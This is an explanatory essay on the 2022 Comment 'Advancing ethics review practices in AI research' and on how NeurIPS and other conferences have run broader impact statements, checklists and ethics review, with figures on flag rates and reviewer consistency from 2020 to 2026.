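# "Advancing ethics review practices in AI research" (Srikumar et al., 2022) and its recommendations

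## Why did AI conferences begin to ask about the harms of research?

*Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay et al., 2022) is a four-page Comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on how the AI field should check its papers for harm to society. Its eleven authors were led by Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together universities, companies, civil society groups and media organisations. They wrote it because several conferences and journals had started such checks separately, and few people had studied whether the checks helped. The Comment deals with downstream harm, which comes from the later use of published research rather than from the research process. For example, a fraudster could use a published method for imitating voices, even if nobody was hurt while it was being developed.

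### Conferences as gatekeepers

Researchers in most sciences publish their results in journals, but AI researchers usually submit theirs to conferences. *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), by the Partnership on AI, CIFAR (a Canadian research organisation) and the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British one), compares the two. Conferences accept papers on the strength of peer review and archive the ones that authors present. Two of the largest are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Authors submit papers by a fixed deadline, and other researchers in the field review and score them. An area chair oversees the reviewers for a batch of papers and recommends a decision on each paper. The program chairs, a handful of researchers who run that year's selection, make the final decisions.

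*Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process* reports that the conference drew 4,990 submissions and needed 3,931 reviewers and area chairs. It gives as a reason for studying the process that publication in a top venue often has a significant effect on a researcher's career. This effect gives conference organisers leverage. Program chairs who add a required section to the submission form can have thousands of research groups writing it within months, without a law or a new institution. But this leverage comes late, after researchers have chosen the question, collected the data and trained the models.

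### What institutional review boards leave out

Universities already had institutional review boards (IRBs) to judge the ethics of research. An IRB checks research plans before a study starts, to protect the people who take part. In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule requires IRB approval for federally funded research on human subjects. *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas et al., 2022) lists informed consent, the risks to subjects and the fair selection of subjects among the rule's criteria.

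In a hypothetical but ordinary study, a team downloads a public collection of photographs, pays online workers to label the faces, trains a face-recognition model and reports better accuracy than earlier systems. The people in the photographs never consented, but many research ethics guidelines exempt work on public or repurposed datasets from review, a gap that the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in *Looking before we leap* (2022). The labellers are workers rather than research subjects, so an IRB would not usually consider their pay or any disturbing images they have to look at. Two years later, the police might arrest a man who had no part in the study because the model falsely matched his face. Under the Common Rule, an IRB should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that a study produces, so it would have to set aside any concern about police use.

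In practice, IRBs consider a wider range of risks than the regulations suggest. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting people in research, found in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that IRBs regularly consider risks to people outside a study, such as the sexual partners of volunteers in a vaccine trial, and recommended that they do so. The committee also acknowledged that studies of data that do not identify individuals, which largely escape IRB review, may still harm whole groups when their findings are published. It left that problem to sponsors, institutions, investigators and others, including journal editors, whose closest equivalents in AI are conference program chairs.

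A few networking and security conferences had already begun to consider some of the harms of research. In 2015, the program committee of SIGCOMM, a networking conference, debated a paper that measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. After long debate, the committee published it with a statement at the top noting the controversy. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl et al., 2021) argues from this case that a research community oversees itself poorly where it has not yet agreed on norms. The SIGCOMM committee disagreed only about how researchers had treated the people in their study, and there is far more to disagree about when a committee considers harm from how research is later used.

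### From a proposal to a rule

The Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, was an early champion of using peer review to address the downstream harms of research. In *It's Time to Do Something*, first posted in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computer scientists described the benefits of their work and almost never the harms, as if doctors reported what a treatment cured and ignored its side effects. They proposed that reviewers require every paper and grant proposal to consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative. They added that many reviewers could start with the next paper they reviewed, without waiting for permission, and cite the post as their justification.

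Hecht and colleagues suggested press coverage as a first test of "reasonable". Under this test, researchers should address any relevant harm that had received significant media attention and support their discussion with citations. Someone presenting a new blockchain system, for example, would have to discuss its energy use.

The proposal predicted that the exercise would show that some research does more harm than good. Researchers in that position should first say what further technology or policy could tip the balance. If nothing could, reviewers should be very critical of a grant application, since taxpayers have no reason to fund work that hurts them. A conference should still publish the paper, but a researcher who kept choosing antisocial projects should find it hard to get or keep a job, as a plagiarist does. This penalty is much harsher than the "small change" the proposal advertised.

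In February 2020 the NeurIPS organisers announced a milder rule: every submission had to include a broader impact statement discussing the possible effects of the research on society, good and bad. Researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that the discussion did not apply. The organisers explained that the field's influence was growing and that researchers should think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as the useful products. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell et al., 2020), which announced a workshop at that year's conference, traced the rule partly to concerns about research that NeurIPS itself had published. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, gave an example from the previous year's conferences: an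 algorithm that wrote comments and could spread misinformation on social media.

Alongside the statement, the organisers introduced an ethics flag, which a reviewer or chair could raise to refer a submission for ethics review. In this additional review, people recruited to judge ethical concerns examined the paper. It could then be rejected, or accepted on the condition that its authors made specified changes.

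Authors had reason to be unsure how their broader impact statements would affect acceptance at NeurIPS. In the call for papers, reproduced in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, the organisers warned that they might reject a submission on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat that reviewers and area chairs would judge only technical contributions, and that the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers. But in guidance quoted by Prunkl and colleagues, the organisers said that reviewers would check whether authors had addressed broader impact adequately, though a poor statement alone would not be grounds for rejection.

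### The objections

Some researchers met the rule with confusion, scepticism and even hostility. A common complaint was that nobody can foresee what people will do with a general method. Prunkl and colleagues accepted much of this. One machine-learning technique may have a great many applications, and even social scientists who specialise in predicting social effects find it hard. Hecht and colleagues had anticipated the complaint. They argued that researchers already make predictions, since papers and grant proposals routinely promise future benefits. They added that many harms were obvious years ahead, such as the job losses that self-driving vehicles could bring.

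The first half of that answer is hard to dispute, because an author who cannot foresee any uses should not promise good ones. The second half is weaker. It is easy to see what a self-driving vehicle might do to drivers' jobs, because its application is obvious. A paper on a faster way to train models has no such obvious application, so an honest statement about it might be two sentences long.

Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto worried instead that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues". He wanted to leave social impact to the researchers who study it, and suggested making the conference's corporate sponsors publish statements about their own effects on society. Raji called the idea that only specialists should evaluate a model "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". But she acknowledged that her own education had given her no real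 vocabulary for the subject, and thought this was why people were alarmed.

Prunkl and colleagues hoped to make the rule work, but they partly agreed with Grosse. They pointed out that few people would ask an ethicist to assess whether a definition of fairness is computationally feasible, and they saw as little reason to expect good social analysis from a computer scientist. But technical researchers do know where a method fails and what someone could build with it. The most useful evidence they cite comes from nanoscience, where Owen and Goldberg studied a British funding call that required applicants to list the environmental, health, societal and other risks of their projects. Very few applicants addressed environmental impacts, and none addressed future societal ones. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews afterwards, they said they had lacked guidance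 and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This was one pilot in another field, but it suggests that Grosse was right about what untrained authors would write, and that they can do better with help.

Other critics thought that the harm was somebody else's responsibility. Raji, who co-chaired the NeurIPS ethics review in 2021, calls this the "over-the-wall" paradigm: the researcher tosses a finding over a wall to engineers, who build a tool and toss it over another wall to users, and the researcher holds the engineers responsible for what follows. She gave two replies at a workshop in February 2022, which the Partnership on AI, CIFAR and the Ada Lovelace Institute recorded. The first was that a growing share of conference papers comes from company laboratories or from work with them, so research and product development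 are often not clearly separated. The second was that some ethical problems arise in the research itself, for instance from a harmful study design or a breach of copyright. The first reply is strong against a company team whose paper describes part of next year's product, but weaker against a university theorist. The second is mostly about how researchers carry out their work, which these critics were not disputing.

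Srikumar and colleagues also record the fear that such procedures could restrict open scientific inquiry. Joe Redmon, co-creator of the object-detection system YOLO, supported the rule but gave this fear some substance. He told Grosse that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its possible dangers, and that almost no face-recognition research would get published if people took broader impact seriously. He meant this as an argument for the rule, but opponents could have used it as an argument against. Hecht and colleagues had tried to calm the fear by insisting that conferences publish even net-harmful papers, and the NeurIPS organisers had promised not to reject any paper over the impact statement alone. Neither assurance covered a paper whose subject the ethics reviewers found objectionable.

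Prunkl and colleagues saw both possible benefits and risks in impact statements. The statements might warn policymakers earlier, since regulation usually lags well behind new technology. They might also prompt technical work on fixes, lead researchers towards more useful projects, and show where the field agrees about a danger. But a statement that understates a risk gives readers false security, and a compulsory section at the end of a finished paper may give authors the impression that ethics is an afterthought. Company researchers also have a reason to mention only minor risks, because their employers may not want the serious ones published. Prunkl and colleagues thought success was "by no means guaranteed". They also criticised the organisers for never explaining precisely what the statements were for, which made it impossible to tell whether they were working.

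### The checklist of 2021

In March 2021, a little over a year after the rule was announced, the NeurIPS 2021 program chairs replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which they described in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). Authors answer its questions on reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact when they submit a paper. The chairs had considered feedback from the 2020 author survey and that year's workshop, and had talked to researchers inside and outside the conference. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more freedom in how they wrote about it. The chairs also wanted authors to think about these matters earlier, so they included the questions in the paper template.

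Authors answered "yes", "no" or "n/a" and could add a short justification. Answering "no" was not a ground for rejection, and the chairs promised to tell reviewers to reward candour about limitations and harms. Ethics review continued as a separate process. That year's organisers also published ethics guidelines, with criteria for ethics review and specific questions for authors, such as whether a method could directly facilitate injury to living beings. In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) admitted that no public guidance of this kind had existed before, described the 2020 effort as an experiment, and named Prunkl and colleagues among those who had asked for more structure.

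The change addressed the complaints about guidance and burden, but it had drawbacks. The 2020 statement had not counted towards the page limit, whereas any discussion of harm now had to share that space with technical material. The chairs did raise the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the room for societal impacts. They also let authors leave the checklist out of the published version of an accepted paper. A policymaker who wanted to know what researchers feared could no longer turn to a dedicated statement, as in a 2020 paper. The discussion might be anywhere in a 2021 paper, or missing because the authors had ticked "no".

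## What does the 2022 Comment recommend, and on what grounds?

By the end of 2022, NeurIPS had tried a statement and then a checklist, and nobody could say with much confidence whether either had changed how researchers worked. Srikumar and colleagues base their recommendations on this lack of evidence. In their Comment, published on 14 December 2022, a day after the Ada Lovelace Institute's much longer report on research ethics committees, they ask the field to study what existing forms of ethics review do, try them in more places, and hold regular meetings where organisers and others can compare results. They do not propose a new form of review.

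Three of the eleven authors worked at the Partnership on AI: Srikumar, Hudson Hongo and Rebecca Finlay, its chief executive. Three worked at companies: Grace Abuhamad at ServiceNow, Rosie Campbell at OpenAI, and Joelle Pineau at Meta AI, who was also at McGill University. Carolyn Ashurst was at the Alan Turing Institute, Joseph Lindley at Lancaster University, and Aviv Ovadya at Harvard's Belfer Center. Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe was at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, and Sara Jordan at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington.

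Most of these people already favoured ethics review. The Comment cites studies of the 2020 impact statements that Abuhamad and Ashurst had each co-written. The journal names only one peer reviewer, Carina Prunkl, and the Comment is meant to extend her 2021 call for public deliberation on impact statements. The Comment is therefore a good guide to what supporters thought after two years of practice, but less reliable on whether the field needed the practice at all.

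### What conferences already asked for

Srikumar and colleagues place existing ethics review practices on a scale according to how each requires authors to analyse ethical questions and write up the result. The main types are impact statements and checklists, both of which NeurIPS has used, and codes of ethics.

A team with a new face-recognition method would have faced very different ethics requirements depending on where it submitted. ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) required authors to acknowledge a code of ethics but did not expect them to discuss ethics unless necessary, although reviewers could flag a paper that might break the code. *Nature Machine Intelligence* would have asked for a statement because the work identifies people. Most other conferences and journals had not started any review of this kind, including the top computer vision conferences,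 where such a team would most naturally submit.

### Measuring the effects

On measurement, Srikumar and colleagues recommend that organisers first say what a requirement should do for the individual author and for the field. The NeurIPS organisers had never precisely explained the purpose of theirs. Authors might be meant to reflect on how their work could affect society. For the field, the aim might be a culture of shared responsibility and, in the longer run, ways to identify and reduce harms. Organisers need to decide which of these they want before they can judge their results, because a statement that nobody reads can still make its author think, but it won't reduce harm unless somebody acts on it.

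The Comment recommends that organisers and editors then survey authors and reviewers, have information scientists analyse the answers, and publish what they learn. Its reason is that predicting distant effects is an abstract exercise that easily turns into box-ticking. The limited evidence available suggested this too. In one survey, most researchers reported spending less than two hours on their statements. But all of the studies came from one year of one conference, NeurIPS 2020.

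Srikumar et al. also suggest measuring whether researchers become more explicit in their papers about the downsides of their work, "a preliminary metric" they take from Hecht and colleagues. A closer analysis could follow the steps by which a paper leads to harm. For a method of imitating voices, an analyst would ask what products it makes possible (synthetic speech), how people might use those products (impersonation), and how that would affect society (more fraud and less trust in telephone calls).

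### Trying review in more fields

Srikumar and colleagues recommend trialling ethics review in subfields that expect their work to be used in hiring, policing and healthcare, partly because researchers' attitudes may differ between subfields. NeurIPS, which is largely a conference on methods and theory, began ethics review before the computer vision conferences, whose papers are much closer to practical use. Srikumar and colleagues thought the field would have learned more by starting with the more applied conferences.

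The Comment allows that organisers may find it easier to begin with a voluntary scheme, since there is no accepted best practice to follow yet. Authors and reviewers could get used to the exercise, nobody would have a reason to game it, and organisers could learn how best to run it.

More experiments help only if somebody evaluates them, and experience in computer security suggests what happens otherwise. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 researchers about ethics procedures at the four leading security conferences. One senior interviewee said that every program chair wants to try something new, and that "we conduct a little too many experiments without evaluating them". Half of the interviewees noted that guidelines changed from year to year even within one conference, which made them hard to follow. The conferences had also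 never explicitly stated their goals. An AI conference that took only the Comment's advice on experiments could easily have the same problems.

### Meeting to compare results

Srikumar and colleagues argue that ethical codes have not been enough in scientific communities that lack shared norms, and that people form norms by talking to each other. They want regular international meetings of conference organisers and journal editors with funders, research leaders, social scientists, legal scholars, public-interest advocates and policymakers. For the near term, they suggest modest steps such as an annual workshop on ethics review at the major AI conferences, public panels, and workshops where people go through ethics statements together.

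"Advancing ethics review practices in AI research" cites meetings in biology as precedents. Scientists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, and funders met in Bermuda in the 1990s to discuss sharing genomic data. The Comment credits such gatherings with setting norms for research and creating institutions that anticipate risk. The comparison is encouraging but rather loose. Each of these meetings dealt with one technique or one kind of data, whereas AI ethics review has to cover everything from optimisation theory to predictive policing. Funders can also attach conditions to their money, but the forum proposed in the Comment would have no power of its own and would depend on each conference to adopt whatever it agreed.

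### The stronger proposals of 2021

The Partnership on AI's white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommended much more than the Comment, which followed nineteen months later. Rosie Campbell, then on the Partnership's staff, led the work, and the acknowledgements name at least eight of the Comment's eleven authors. Two of the white paper's six recommendations are for individual researchers, who should disclose more in their papers and make it normal to discuss consequences with colleagues. Two are for research leaders, who should look for harmful consequences early in a project and commend the people who find them. The other two are for conferences and journals, which should widen their peer review criteria and set up a separate review for risky papers.

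Suppose a team has found a better way to swap faces in video. Under these recommendations, the team's paper would explain what is new, name a legitimate use such as film effects, and discuss the obvious misuse, fake pornography of real people. It would also report how much computing power the team used, which indicates how costly it would be for someone else to build the same thing. Peer reviewers would judge only whether the paper dealt seriously with the consequences, much as they judge whether it deals properly with earlier literature. A separate panel with members from several disciplines would consider whether the paper was too dangerous to publish. If the paper was otherwise good enough, the panel would look for a way to publish it in some form. It could redact details that help abusers, release the work in stages as OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-2, or give the code only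 to vetted people.

Partnership on AI tried to keep the burden proportionate by recommending that authors concentrate on what their own paper adds. For a small advance, a sentence citing an earlier discussion might be enough. This would spare readers many repetitive paragraphs about risks such as surveillance. The rule works less well when a small improvement is enough to make people widely adopt a harmful technology. Partnership on AI acknowledges this exception in a footnote to its white paper and leaves such cases to the separate panel.

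The white paper also describes how the scheme could go wrong. Authors who fear rejection may hide the most serious risks, so Partnership on AI warned panels not to base their decisions solely on the risks that authors report. This helps, but authors still have an incentive to withhold risks, because mentioning a danger that nobody else has noticed makes a difficult review more likely. A discussion of misuse may also serve as a "roadmap" for people who want to cause harm. The proposed remedy for this problem is better. Authors still write the discussion for the reviewers, and the conference redacts parts of it before publication.

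This idea also had a model in biology. The United States set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and it has advised on whether to publish risky life sciences research. Partnership on AI wanted the AI field to consider something similar without waiting for a disaster. But it noted that the board is a national body with uncertain authority. In the dispute over research on the H5N1 flu virus, the board recommended redactions, then reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether the researchers would have complied. The white paper also suggested possible risk levels for AI research, similar to laboratory biosafety levels. Work that lets people impersonate others, or makes some activity vastly easier to scale, would get closer scrutiny.

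The Comment includes almost none of this. Srikumar and colleagues mention the biosecurity board as history, and they describe the white paper's call for wider peer review criteria but leave out the separate panel. They don't explain the change. A likely reason is that the white paper had already found no agreement in the field on what counts as risky research, which makes it hard to ask conferences to withhold such research.

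### The workshop of February 2022

Between the two publications, the Partnership on AI, CIFAR and the Ada Lovelace Institute brought 29 participants together to discuss what conference organisers could do. Srikumar was one of the workshop's organisers, and Finlay, Abuhamad and Pineau took part. The participants worked through five ideas in detail:

- Combine checklists with open-ended writing. A checklist gets people started, but authors may stop at the harms it lists.
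- Train authors and reviewers, through exercises rather than lectures. Some reviewers at earlier conferences had flagged harmless papers and missed worrying ones.
- Invite people whom AI systems affect, pay their costs, and ask them what they would like in return.
- Give awards for careful ethical work, and perhaps deny other awards to papers that show little ethical awareness.
- Slow the field down with rolling deadlines and the option to revise and resubmit.

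The idea of inviting affected people came partly from Kristy Milland, a former crowdworker who had gone into law. She described the online workers who label datasets and take part in studies but are largely invisible in the resulting papers. Participants added that some IRBs approve crowdwork faster than other research on people, which gives researchers in a hurry a reason to use it.

Participants broadly agreed that "carrots are better than sticks" for enforcement. They did suggest a stricter measure for authors who resubmit a rejected paper to another conference, as often happens: organisers could require them to include the earlier reviews. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) makes a similar proposal, based on the finding that once a conference has rejected a paper, its authors often drop the concessions they made to reviewers.

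The workshop report offers its ideas as options for organisers to pilot. The Comment addresses the more general question of how to tell which such options are worth keeping.

### How well does the argument hold up?

No one seems to have published a rebuttal to the Comment. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds the Partnership on AI, posted a short, friendly summary. *Science in the Era of ChatGPT, Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2023) cites it only as a record of new review practices at conferences and journals. Its weak points have therefore received little public scrutiny, though later work is relevant to several of them.

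Voluntary schemes are hard to reconcile with the call for measurement. The authors who volunteer are probably the ones who already think about harm, so a conference that compares their papers with the rest will mostly measure differences between authors rather than the effect of the scheme. Such schemes also miss the papers that matter most. One person told Hantke and colleagues that the worst problems come from authors who "don't realize that ethics is applicable". Two senior interviewees recalled a service that advised authors on ethics before submission, which closed partly because few people used it. Audio research conferences make ethics statements optional, if they leave room for them at all, and *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that authors underused them and often failed to engage with the ethical implications of their work.

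Srikumar and colleagues propose the voluntary scheme only as a starting point, and mandatory statements can fail too. After one security conference made ethics sections mandatory, two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied text from other papers or had a language model write it. A conference could also get decent evidence from a voluntary scheme by inviting a random half of its authors to write a statement, then comparing everyone it invited, including those who declined, with everyone it did not. The Comment doesn't suggest this, but it doesn't rule it out either. Reviewers can still flag papers whose authors see no problem in their own work, as they could at ICLR.

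A deeper problem with the proposed metric is that it measures text, and authors can write more frankly about a danger without changing anything else. Nishi and colleagues followed 446 papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged and that authors resubmitted after a rejection or withdrawal. In 153 of them, the authors mainly changed how they framed or discussed the concern and left the research as it was. A count of franker papers could include many of these as progress. It could also miss real progress, since a team that gives up a dangerous project has no downsides to report. Language models can also now write a candid-sounding paragraph on request, so such text is weaker evidence of thought than it was in 2022.

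The best defence of the metric is that harm is nearly impossible to measure at this stage. It may come years later, after many other people have built on the paper, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the review. Text, by contrast, is available immediately and in large quantities. The authors also call the metric preliminary and say that it measures behaviour in the community. That is reasonable for a first look, provided that organisers then check whether anything besides the wording has changed, for example by recording whether researchers restricted access to a dataset or added a safety test.

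The Comment's most practical gap is that it sets no standard for rejecting or withholding a paper. Conferences were already making such decisions. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2022), published a month earlier, reported 31 submissions with confirmed ethical issues. The ethics chairs considered four of them severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, and left the final decision to the track chairs.

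Srikumar and colleagues could answer that norms have to come first. Partnership on AI had noted that when journals wrote ethical guidelines for stem cell research, they followed the lead of an international society of stem cell researchers. AI had no comparable agreement. A standard from eleven authors, some of them at companies whose papers it would govern, would have carried little authority. This is a good reason not to write a universal rule but a weaker reason to say nothing, because chairs still have to make decisions without a standard, and their decisions differ. One of the security researchers had seen a leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another leading conference accept the same paper.

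Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) took a middle course in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, a report for the Computing Research Association. They recommend that a separate, multidisciplinary committee review flagged papers, which could be conditionally accepted in the meantime. They also want organisers to publish the number of ethics reviews and, in broad categories, their outcomes, and would make this a condition of sponsorship by professional organisations. The field could adopt these measures without first agreeing on which papers are unacceptable. After a few years, organisers would at least know how often their colleagues reject papers on ethical grounds.

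## How have conferences run ethics review, and how consistent are the results?

About a year before the Comment appeared, the NeurIPS chairs published *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). It describes the process as "educational, not prohibitive" and gives figures for each stage, including some that reflect badly on the process.

### A flagged paper at NeurIPS 2021

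At least three technical reviewers normally read each paper. Any one of them could refer it for ethics review by ticking a box for ethical concerns, and could also name the expertise needed, such as privacy or legal compliance. Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. Topics that raised concerns that year included converting one person's voice into another's.

An algorithm then matched each flagged paper with two ethics reviewers. The chairs had recruited 105 of them, many from outside machine learning, and each had four or five papers on average. Their expertise did not match the concerns raised very well. Ninety-two knew about discrimination and bias, which technical reviewers raised for 34 papers, but only 13 knew about legal compliance, which was raised for 28. Two ethics reviews were completed for 202 papers and one for 48, while about 14 papers received none.

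Ethics reviewers could not start until the technical reviews were in. The voice-conversion team would therefore have learned of the flag while writing its first response to reviewers. It would have seen the ethics reviews only later, during a discussion open to the authors, the technical reviewers and the area chair. Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews.

The ethics reviewers often asked only for a fuller discussion of harms or limitations. In other cases they wanted more experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could obtain the code. The most serious cases went to the ethics review chairs and program chairs, who conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which were eventually accepted. The chairs rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the changes before the final version was due. A journal with no fixed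 publication date might have waited. The separate track for datasets and benchmarks joined the process late. Its reviewers flagged ten papers, and the conference rejected one of them partly for ethical reasons.

Reviewers flagged 52 papers for "inappropriate potential applications and impact", the category closest to downstream harm, which is the Comment's main subject. These made up only about a fifth of the flags. Most of the rest concerned how the researchers had worked, such as whether they had obtained consent or used a dataset that its creators had withdrawn.

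### Would another committee flag the same papers?

That year's program chairs also ran a peer review experiment that happened to test the consistency of ethics flags (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). They copied a random 10% of submissions and sent each original and its copy to separate committees, without telling either about the duplication. When the first reviews came out, 882 of these papers were still under review. The committees for the originals had flagged 23 of them and the committees for the copies had flagged 22, but both had flagged only three of the same papers.

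If the committees had flagged papers at random at these rates, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 ÷ 882, or about 0.6 papers. An overlap of three or more would occur only about once in fifty tries, so the flags were probably not purely random. But for 39 of the 42 papers flagged by either set of committees, the flag depended on which committee reviewed the paper. The overlap is also so small that a second run could easily have produced one or six.

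Peer review is inconsistent about more than ethics. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other, while 87% of the papers that one committee flagged would not have been flagged by the other. Rare things are harder to agree on than common ones, so a fairer comparison is with the papers that committees picked out for talks and other special attention, which were about as rare as flagged ones. One set of committees chose 29 and the other 25, again with three in common. Reviewers thus agreed about as poorly on which papers were outstanding as on which were ethically worrying.

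The consequences are different, though. An author who isn't selected for a talk still has a published paper that others can judge, while a worrying paper that nobody flags may be published without any ethics specialist having looked at it.

Reviewers on the same committee rarely flagged the same paper either. Only eight papers at the conference were flagged by more than one reviewer. Some reviewers may have seen no need to repeat a colleague's flag, but the duplicated papers suggest this is not the main explanation.

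### False flags and missed papers

Ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often, although their question was easier because someone had already picked out the papers. The percentages that Bengio and colleagues give imply that, where a paper had two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw an issue in about 39% of cases, neither did in about 35%, and they split on the remaining 26%. They therefore agreed about three times in four, compared with about half the time if they had answered at random. They agreed less often on whether the authors had acknowledged the issue adequately, disagreeing on about 35% of the papers.

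Neither specialist found an ethical issue in roughly a third of the papers with two ethics reviews. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers they disliked, for instance because the results were badly presented. Others had flagged plagiarism, which was outside the scope of ethics review. The chairs accepted the blame for that because they had listed plagiarism as an example on the form.

Reviewers missed some worrying papers, though nobody can count how many. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for terms related to surveillance and the generation of faces or voices, and they found papers that no reviewer had flagged. They recommended doing this systematically in future, and their successors searched for similar terms in 2022. A keyword search treats every paper alike, which is an advantage because reviewers flagged papers so inconsistently.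 However, it finds only the kinds of problem that somebody has already thought of, so it will probably miss a paper that creates a new danger.

NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew flagged papers more often. This does not show that the flags hurt the papers' chances, because some reviewers flagged badly written papers that would probably have failed anyway.

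### From the 2020 pilot to 2025

The 2021 process was very different from the 2020 pilot, in which ethics reviewers saw only flagged papers that had also received strong technical reviews. There were 13 such papers, according to the program chairs' account in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. The conference rejected four and conditionally accepted seven. The blogger could not tell what criteria the chairs had used, and worried that rejecting unethical work could easily lead to rejecting papers whose questions or results somebody disliked.

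In 2021 the chairs sent every flagged paper to ethics review, even if it was technically weak, so that all the authors could learn from the comments. This brought many more papers into ethics review and made rejection on ethical grounds a much smaller part of the process.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Ethics reviewers | Reported outcomes on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reviewed | 22 | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted |
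| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 105 | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 (4.4% or 4.6%) | 128 | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | 396 | not given |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.5%) | 377 | not given |
| 2025 | 21,575 (main track) | not given | 641 | not given |

The 2022 row has two totals because NeurIPS published two sets of figures. In November 2022, its ethics chairs reported 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the dataset track. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave the 2022 figures as 362 and 112 in a table marked "preliminary", without explaining the change.

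The difference between the counts affects how one reads the trend. The 2023 chairs were "heartened" that fewer dataset papers had been flagged even though submissions to that track had more than doubled, and they took the trends as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Their figures show a fall from 112 to 107, but the earlier count of 81 would make it a rise. The flag rate in that track fell either way, but the overall rate then rose again, to 5.48% in the NeurIPS (2024) fact sheet. Researchers are unlikely to have become careless within a year. A flag rate can rise because papers get worse, reviewers become more alert or the form changes, and one cannot tell from the totals which of these happened.

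Changes to the form affected the breakdown by topic. In 2022, reviewers gave no area of concern or chose "I don't know" for 118 of the main-track flags. The chairs removed both options in 2023, so reviewers had to name at least one area. Flags for discrimination and bias then rose from 47 to 122. Some of that increase may be real, but much of it could come from reviewers who would have left the question blank the year before.

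As NeurIPS grew, it published less about what happened to flagged papers. Its 2023 post and 2024 fact sheet give the number of flags but no decisions. Its 2025 fact sheet gives only the number of ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2025). So outsiders can tell how many papers reviewers flagged in 2024, but not how many had a real problem or whether the conference rejected any.

Growth probably also makes flagging less consistent. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) says that recruiting on such a scale brings in less experienced reviewers and area chairs, which adds noise to decisions. These reviewers and area chairs also decide which papers the ethics reviewers see.

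### The NeurIPS rules in 2026

NeurIPS still does not require an impact statement. Its main-track handbook keeps the checklist but does not require a section called "broader impacts" (NeurIPS, 2026).

Ethics reviewers only advise. The call for ethics reviewers from NeurIPS (2026) describes the main program committee as the "sole decision-making process" for acceptance. The committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the Code of Ethics, but the organisers expect this to be rare. After past rejections of this kind, they gave authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Each ethics reviewer takes up to five papers and has two weeks in July for the main round.

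The NeurIPS Code of Ethics, first published in full in 2023, contains some of the standards for rejection that the Comment lacked. The conference does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity. In most of the other provisions, NeurIPS asks authors to consider or communicate a risk, and the committee judges whether they have done enough.

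Under the 2026 review form, reviewers should also flag a paper for ethics review when they are unsure about a concern, such as a possible privacy problem. They should take clear violations straight to the area chair, so that specialists don't have to confirm them. The form's list of concerns focuses more on downstream harm than the 2021 list did, with separate entries for deception and harassment, environmental impact, and human rights.

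Ethical concerns that fall well short of a gross violation can, however, lead to a paper's rejection. The scoring guide lists "unaddressed ethical considerations" as a possible reason for the lowest score and says that a paper given either of the two highest scores should have none. The handbook gives the example of a paper that fails to discuss how people could misuse its method. The area chair may ask for a revision or reject the paper, as with any other fixable flaw. Because such a rejection need not involve an ethics reviewer, even a complete count of ethics reviews and their outcomes would understate how often ethics affects a decision.

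Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap by reading the reviews. NeurIPS does not publicly label papers as flagged during ethics review, and authors choose afterwards whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This protects authors from being shamed over a false flag, which is reasonable given how common false flags are, but it also makes the studies that the Comment called for harder to do.

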